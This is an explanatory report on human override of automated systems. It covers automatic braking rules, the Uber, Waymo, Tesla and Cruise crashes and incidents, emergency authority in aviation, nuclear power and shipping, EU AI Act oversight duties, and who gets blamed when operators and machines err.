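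FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks, and automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. For other cases, NHTSA relies on investigating defects and ordering recalls once cars are on the road. This lets it examine each fault in context, but it can be slow. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that an investigation of certain Freightliner lorries, opened in May 2023 and covering 18 complaints of false braking, was still active in late 2026. Some of the lorries had stopped completely in a traffic lane.

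On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking requirements from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Two years earlier, NHTSA had been more optimistic, noting that one inexpensive car had already met the requirements in testing and that, in an insurance institute's test at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles avoiding the target in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year.

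The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. By the end of 2023, 20 manufacturers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles under a voluntary commitment, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

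### Tempe, 2018

Fear of spurious braking had already led Uber to build a delay into its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of them, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted what it detected:

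| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
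| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path and too late to steer around; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

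Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

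Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This fear had some basis. In the previous 18 months, other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though unnecessary braking may not have caused all of those crashes.

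After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² then would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph (28 km/h), ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. The earlier classification errors had a greater effect, because the car still had room to stop when the software first identified a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres.

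The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds of up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car when braking would have begun.

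This left the operator as the main protection, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Even an immediate alert would have given her only 1.2 seconds to react. She had looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again only about a second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down.

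The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people are bad at such repetitive monitoring. Managers seldom checked the videos from the camera facing the operator. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

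Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's braking system on. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This result is encouraging, but Uber was testing the software on an accident it already understood, and the test does not show how often the new version would brake unnecessarily.

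Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Help from a remote operator

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to provide human judgement when nobody is in the driver's seat. The software can request their help, for example when roadworks have closed a lane. The car slows or stops and sends images to a worker, who answers a question or suggests a route. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, says its software remains in control of the driving and does not rely solely on the worker's input.

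Communication delays are one reason why remote staff usually advise rather than steer. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and a command takes as long to return, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time. If the driver also needs three seconds to understand the scene, the distance grows to almost 50 metres. A lost connection would be worse, because nobody would be steering. Advice suits a car that has already stopped, because a few more seconds of delay then usually do little harm.

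Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June 2026 US proposal that would let manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in cars without manual driving controls. The car's own systems would have to control the brakes, including in an emergency, so a manufacturer could not rely only on braking commands sent from outside the car.

The proposal would also remove a passenger's direct override. NHTSA is concerned that passengers might press a pedal by accident or misuse it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* reports that the agency expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to tell the car to stop, but sets no standard for it. A stop request can be safer than a pedal if the software responds by choosing a suitable place to stop, such as beyond a railway crossing. But a passenger who smells smoke may need to get out at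 once, and the car's sensors may not detect the smoke. Continuing to move can also be more dangerous than stopping immediately, as when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and then dragged her while pulling over.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put many traffic lights out. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

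Waymo publicly explained the stoppages a few days later. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst, so staff fell behind and some cars waited for answers.

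A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. In a hypothetical example, a team can answer 100 requests a minute from cars and normally receives 40. If a power cut raises demand to 120 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one must wait six minutes for an answer. A test with one car would not reveal the problem, because each confirmation may take only 30 seconds of a worker's time. Any event that confuses many cars at once can have this effect.

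The confirmation checks also caused a problem that did not appear in normal service. Other vehicles can usually pass one waiting car, but many cars waiting at junctions where the lights have failed can block buses and emergency vehicles. The checks may then do more harm than the rare errors they prevent.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which both regulate robotaxis, said they were looking into the event. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The change lets the software decide more on its own in the situation that overwhelmed its human advisers. It should shorten the queue, but if the software misjudges dark junctions, fewer people will be able to catch the error. Waymo reported how many junctions its cars crossed but not how long the delayed cars waited, so outsiders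 cannot use its account to compare the risk from delays with the risk from uncaught errors.

### What police and fire crews can do

California has given emergency crews more influence over driverless cars. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law whose main duties began in July 2026, requires companies to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a police officer or firefighter beside it can talk to a remote worker. State regulations adopted in 2026 require companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds.

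Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This protects crews from a whole fleet without making them deal with each car. But two minutes is a long time for a fire engine, which travels 1.3 kilometres in that time at 40 km/h.

If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice gives the regulator a record to act on, but it does not get the car off the road. Companies must also explain to emergency crews how to disengage the automated system and remove a car from the road. An officer can then drive the car if it has a steering wheel and pedals, but may have to tow it if it does not.

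Crews still lack a standard control on the outside of every car for stopping it or moving it out of the way. They may also find it hard to tell whether a car is driving itself. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes a federal proposal for cyan lamps to identify self-driving cars, but manufacturers would not have to fit them.

Most of these powers depend on a working connection and available staff. A large power cut can disrupt mobile networks while increasing requests from cars. To keep an emergency line useful, a company needs workers who handle only those calls, and crews need a way to move a blocked car when nobody answers.

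## The operator's authority, duties and liability

An operator who can physically override a machine may still break a regulation, a licence condition or an employer's order by doing so. Aviation, nuclear power and shipping therefore have rules that let the person in charge depart from other rules in an emergency. These rules do not always protect that person from being sued or prosecuted, and fear of either can influence the decision whether to override.

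### Permission to depart from the rules

The American rule for pilots is FAR 91.3, which the King Air's operator cited after the landing near Denver. The pilot in command decides alone, according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send a written report only if the FAA requests it. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, according to FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Drone pilots have the same emergency authority.

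How far a pilot may depart from the rules matters in the King Air case. The flight manual reserved Autoland for emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and pilots must normally obey such restrictions. Losing cabin pressure over mountains was clearly an emergency, but the FAA could still ask whether two pilots who were able to fly needed Autoland to deal with it.

The rule for reactors has more conditions. NRC regulations allow the licence holder to take reasonable action that departs from the licence or its technical specifications (the detailed operating limits attached to it). The action must be immediately needed to protect the public, and there must be no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect the public equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The licence holder must then notify the NRC within an hour, according to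 eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and send a written report within 60 days.

This permission came after the Three Mile Island accident. Denton (1982), in *Publication of Proposed Rule on Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications*, explained that NRC regulations had until then allowed no departures under any circumstances. During the accident, operators needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen gas to push water into the reactor, because the nitrogen could otherwise have entered the core. The technical specifications prohibited this while the reactor was at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the situation. The proposal described companies as "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences.

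The NRC considered requiring its own staff to agree to each departure but decided against it. The requirement would have shifted responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, possibly to an official on site who was not qualified to judge. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide, because ordinary reactor operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. The same worry applies to the NRC's later draft guidance on the rule, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), under which the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, even if they do not hold an operator's licence.

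Part 53, the newer framework for reactors, still permits departures in an emergency. At plants designed to need no human action, a generally licensed operator can approve one, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*.

At sea, the ship's master has authority over emergency decisions. Under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, no one, including the owner, may prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for the safety of life or the protection of the marine environment. The collision regulations also allow a ship to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Neither provision requires a special report to a regulator, but ships must keep records detailed enough to reconstruct a voyage.

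SOLAS protects the master against the employer, whereas FAR 91.3 mainly lets the pilot depart from the regulator's own rules. An airline captain may be legally entitled to depart from a rule and still worry about what the chief pilot will say. The legal right also doesn't enable the pilot to override a hard protection. If banking an Airbus beyond 67 degrees were the only way to avoid a collision, FAR 91.3 might excuse the pilot, but in Normal Law the computers would still stop the aircraft from banking that far.

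### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side, by requiring manufacturers to make human intervention possible. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
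- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, including safety components of electricity, gas and water supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 will not apply directly to most cars, aircraft and trains, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes the separate rules for those vehicles. A shutdown system that compares a pressure reading with a fixed limit is probably not AI under the Act.

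A stop button gives the overseer almost no power over the outcome of an action that lasts a second or two. If a car brakes spuriously at 60 km/h and the driver takes one second to respond, the car has already lost about half its speed. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the better reading is that fitting a stop button is not enough if the overseer can only press it after the harm has happened. A manufacturer could argue that it is enough, because the article sets no minimum time for using the button. No court has yet had to decide the point.

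Under that reading, fast automatic actions could still be legal. Article 14 adjusts oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it, so a company could let people exercise control earlier, by deciding where the system may operate and when to take it out of service. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) call this indirect control, as opposed to the direct power to override a particular decision. They cite an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgement. The delegation had an interest in this view because the United States was developing such weapons, but the experiments on automation bias support its claim about reflexive approval.

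A stop button can be useful even when the operator presses it too late to prevent the first action. MCAS on the 737 MAX pushed the nose down repeatedly, so a crew that could not prevent the first push could still prevent the next. But stopping a system helps only if it can stop in a safe state. An aircraft cannot halt in the air, and when robotaxis in San Francisco stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out, stopping was part of the problem.

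The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve less than its drafters hoped. Students whom Skitka had taught about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### A right to override for residents

Article 14 gives the power to intervene to people whom the system's user has chosen. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, would extend it to people outside the organisation that runs the machine. The proposal covers traffic signals, electricity distribution and the heating and ventilation of public buildings, and it has three levels:

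| Who decides | Reason | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety | 4 hours |
| Designated city official | Harm to fairness, accessibility or service beyond an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious harm that persists or affects the whole system | 30 days |

An override at any level switches the system to a fallback that engineers have tested, such as fixed timings for traffic lights. The time limits resemble those on bypasses in chemical plants.

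One of the agreed limits concerns unequal treatment. During a power shortage, for example, the city would calculate the share of electricity demand that goes unmet among customers with medical or accessibility needs and divide it by the share among everyone else. If 10% of the first group's demand and 5% of the second group's went unmet, the ratio would be 2. Mushkani suggests intervening when the ratio reaches 1.2.

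In a simulated electricity shortage, the ordinary controller produced a ratio of 5.61, and the fallback reduced it to 0.69. Both cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in total, but the fallback reduced the cuts to vulnerable customers from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours and increased the cuts to other customers by the same amount. In a traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds.

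These results come from invented data, and Mushkani set the ordinary power controller's costs in a way that disadvantaged the vulnerable customers, so a large improvement was to be expected. In the proposed procedure, a formula detects the problem and selects the fallback, so the simulations don't measure how often officials or residents would intervene wrongly, which is the main risk of giving more people an override.

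Only the engineer could act quickly enough to affect an emergency in progress. The city official and the civic board would suit systems that make the same kind of decision repeatedly. For example, a civic board could stop the controller from cutting off the same clinic every evening, though it could not prevent an isolated wrong power cut.

### Wootton Bassett, 2015

Emergency authority covers people who depart from a rule because following it would be dangerous. The crew of a steam-hauled excursion train in Wiltshire, England, had no such reason when they overrode a safety system on 7 March 2015. British trains have a warning system that sounds a horn in the cab and applies the brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the warning within a few seconds. Near Wootton Bassett, the driver failed to acknowledge a warning about a temporary speed restriction, so the system applied the brakes.

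The rules required the crew to let the train stop and then to speak to the signaller. Instead, they kept it moving by closing a valve that isolated the system from the brakes. This also disabled a second system, which stops trains that pass a red signal. The train then ran past a red signal and came to rest across a junction that an express had crossed less than a minute earlier. Nobody was hurt.

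The crew wanted to override one brake application, but the valve bypassed the protection for everything that followed. The machine had braked exactly as its designers intended, so nothing suggested an error. An operator who treats a correct automatic action as a nuisance will cancel it, however good the instruments are.

The driver and his employer, West Coast Railway Company, both pleaded guilty to health and safety offences in 2016. The court fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a four-month suspended prison sentence. By convicting the company too, the court recognised that an operator's habits depend partly on the employer's training and supervision. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the operator.

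### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks Tempe is typical. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, when a complex automated system fails, its operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator may have had little control over what happened, but is easy to identify and was the last person who could have acted. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, in which the crew lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

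Her examples show that this can happen but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. Experiments can test whether people assign blame this way. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. One drove while the other watched and could intervene.

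When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. This contradicts a simple version of Elish's argument, in which the human takes the blame regardless. But when both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Elish's prediction holds in this situation, which is the usual one when an operator fails to correct a machine. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that legislators set safety standards instead.

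The same results suggest that a self-interested operator would tend to defer to the machine. An operator who overrides a machine that was right has made the only mistake and takes most of the blame. If the operator defers to a faulty machine, some of the blame falls on the machine, although the operator still takes the larger share.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked about 1,300 people to read a description of a malpractice case and judge it as jurors would. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed with it. In others, the AI had missed it too.

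In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, compared with 50% when the AI had made the same mistake. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The radiologist's error was identical each time. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the 73% fell to about 49%, but the cancer figure changed much less.

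Jurors may have good reason to treat the two cases differently, because a radiologist who rejects a warning had evidence that a colleague without one lacked. The false-alarm rate shows how strong that evidence was, so a court that hears only that the AI was right will tend to judge the radiologist too harshly. The study also omits the opposite error, in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm and the patient is harmed. Its participants each judged a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear weeks of testimony and deliberate together.

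### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, real jurors considered a mistake shared by a driver and a machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

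McGee's conduct was dangerous. The speed limit was 45 mph, and he was pressing the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once during the drive that ended in the crash. But according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he could use Autopilot again after a lockout just by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

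In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the case to go to trial on two theories of defective design, that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to make sure they were watching. She also let a claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because the risks might have been hard to find in the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. As Stempel (2025) reported, she wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The evidence about Tesla's marketing included a statement by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that soon "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

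The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found the evidence more than sufficient and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

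Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features, and that punishing a company for not adding more of them will discourage it from adding any. The plaintiffs had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The brief replies that none was customary in 2019 and that the third could have made the car brake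 unnecessarily.

The objection about spurious braking is serious, as carmakers' dispute with NHTSA shows. It is weak against the other two features, which act before an emergency and do not need to predict a collision. Both were also possible with the technology of the time. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver.

The verdict gives Elish's argument mixed support. The driver took two thirds of the blame, but he had far more control than the operators she has in mind and had ignored repeated warnings. The company's share still cost it $243 million. In most states, however, an injured driver found 67% responsible would receive nothing from the manufacturer, because the law bars people who are mostly at fault from recovering damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)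 notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In those states, a manufacturer found one third responsible for such a crash could owe nothing for the driver's death.

### Deferring despite doubts

An operator who doubts the machine may therefore have a personal reason to leave it alone. Let d be the probability, in the operator's judgement, that the machine is wrong. Let A be the chance of blame after a mistaken override and B the chance of blame after mistaken deference. An operator who wants only to avoid blame will override when:

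d × B > (1 − d) × A

or in other words when d is greater than A ÷ (A + B). If the two mistakes do equal harm, the safest policy is to override whenever d is above 50%. With the brain-bleed figures of 73% and 50%, the self-interested operator waits until d reaches 59%. If a mistaken override brought blame nine times in ten and mistaken deference only one time in ten, the operator would wait until d reached 90%.

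The study of radiologists did not measure exactly these two probabilities, so the 59% is only an illustration. No one has shown that operators calculate this way in a real emergency. With a few seconds to act, they are more likely to follow habits, but fear of blame can shape both those habits and the employer's manual.

Reporting rules can add to the pressure to defer. A reactor crew that departs from its technical specifications must notify the NRC within an hour, and the NRC reviews the decision. A crew that follows them despite doubts does not trigger that report. More generally, an override is usually recorded under someone's name, while a decision to defer may not be recorded at all.

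Deferring more to the machine can be safer. Pilots must follow a TCAS order even when it contradicts a controller, because improvised refusals are more dangerous than unnecessary manoeuvres. But reducing objections through fear of blame does not necessarily make a system safer. For a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 actions, only 1.6% of the objections by the operator in the earlier example were right. If fear halves the objections to right and wrong actions alike, the share that are right stays at 1.6%, halving both the good and the harm that the override does. A rule improves that balance only if it discourages unfounded objections more than well-founded ones.

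The NRC's emergency rule could help, because the 1982 proposal said the agency would penalise a company for departing from its licence only if the action was unreasonable in all the relevant circumstances. The agency accepted that it might disagree with some departures in hindsight. Denton acknowledged that the proposal gave companies little guidance on when they could depart from the licence and gave NRC staff no standards for judging departures. A worried operator would want both the guidance and the standards in advance. The promise also covers only NRC penalties, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing someone or an injured neighbour from suing.

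A stronger rule could protect employees from punishment for any reasonable decision to override or to defer. It would need to cover both, because protecting only overrides would encourage needless ones, while protecting only deference would worsen the existing bias towards deferring. The rule could name the evidence that justifies an override, such as a reading from an independent instrument that contradicts the machine, so that operators would know beforehand when they were protected. European aviation law already limits punishment for staff whose actions match their training and experience, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation. A similar rule would not have protected the crew at Wootton Bassett, who disabled the brakes to avoid a stop.

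Victims could still be compensated under such a rule, because the company can remain liable when the employee is not. That liability would also give the company a reason to fix a misleading display or a bad manual, which the operator usually cannot change. The rule is harder to extend to private motorists like McGee, who have no employer to pay in their place and may have had no training on the system.

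## Establishing what happened after the emergency

A rule that protects reasonable decisions works only if somebody can later establish what the machine did and what the operator could have known. The machine, the operator, a safety investigator and a court may each form a view of the same emergency, from different evidence and for different purposes:

| Fact-finder | What it observes | When | Purpose | Standard of proof | Typical error |
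|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Sensor readings and stored data such as maps | During the event, within milliseconds or seconds | Choosing an action | A threshold that engineers set in advance | Misclassifying a situation its designers did not foresee |
| Operator | Displays, alarms and whatever they can see, hear or feel | During the event, within seconds or minutes | Deciding whether to intervene | Personal judgement, sometimes guided by a procedure | Accepting the machine's output, or an explanation that fits only some of the evidence |
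| Safety investigator | Recorders, wreckage, tests and interviews | Months or years later | Preventing a recurrence | No fixed legal standard; the weight of the evidence | Overestimating how foreseeable the outcome was |
| Court | Evidence that the parties present and the judge admits | Usually years later | Deciding liability or guilt | More likely than not in civil cases; beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones | Trusting an incomplete or misleading record |

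Accident investigators and civil courts can reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. If the evidence puts the chance that a worn part contributed to an accident at 30%, an investigator can sensibly recommend replacing that part everywhere, but a civil court would have to reject a claim that depended on the part having contributed.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped, then moved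 again, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed how the software handled the crash in an analysis included in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute, but it began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It braked because it detected an object in the road, but it had not identified that object as a person.

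After the impact, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which part of the car had hit something. The car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact.

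The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath and reached 12 km/h. Her legs then obstructed a wheel, and the software treated the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

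The main error behind the dragging concerned where the impact had occurred. Exponent ruled out the lost classification as the cause, because after a collision the software responds to an unidentified object as it would to a pedestrian. A reviewer who read only the software's list of detected objects would probably blame the lost classification.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that it should have waited for their guidance. Waiting can block traffic, as Waymo's cars later did during the San Francisco power cut. But by Cruise's count this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, so waiting after such collisions would rarely delay anyone, although false collision signals would cause some unnecessary waits.

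### What Cruise told the regulators

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging that night. According to interview notes in Cruise's filing, one remote worker had seen the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car. Even so, managers initially classified the crash as minor. They had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging, and they spent much of the night trying to correct news stories that blamed Cruise alone.

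A 45-second video that showed the dragging became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. In the meantime, an engineer worked out from other data what had happened, and told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met regulators later that day. What Cruise disclosed varied:

| Recipient | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, at a meeting on 3 October | Staff tried to play the full video, but it cut out before the dragging, which they did not mention |
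| NHTSA, in a written report that afternoon | No mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, in the required ten-day update | "No updates" |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video without the dragging |
| NHTSA, in the 30-day report | The dragging |

Accounts of other conversations conflict. Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023) that a Cruise manager telephoned her on 3 October and said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote staff. She said he neither mentioned that it had moved again nor offered her a video. Cruise employees said the commission had declined an offer to see the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only part of the video,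 while Cruise's staff recalled playing all of it. A forensic review could not determine which video they had used.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine these disclosures. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them.

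Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Its acceptance of the charge is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. The full disclosure to the city's agencies supports that conclusion, but the written reports do not, because a failed internet connection cannot explain what they left out. However, a company may accept a charge to avoid the risk of a trial, and no trial tested either account.

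### Correcting the record

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the full video, which Cruise had sent at the agency's request on the afternoon after the crash. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

Exponent's analysis corrected the technical account, but Cruise had commissioned it. Stanford CIS (2024) described Exponent as known for working with defendants and criticised its report's heavy redaction. Koopman used the published parts to highlight earlier decisions by the car. It had accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds the woman spent crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but had not considered that they might collide. An outsider could find this only because Cruise had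 waived legal privilege and published the report.

Three government penalties followed:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information.
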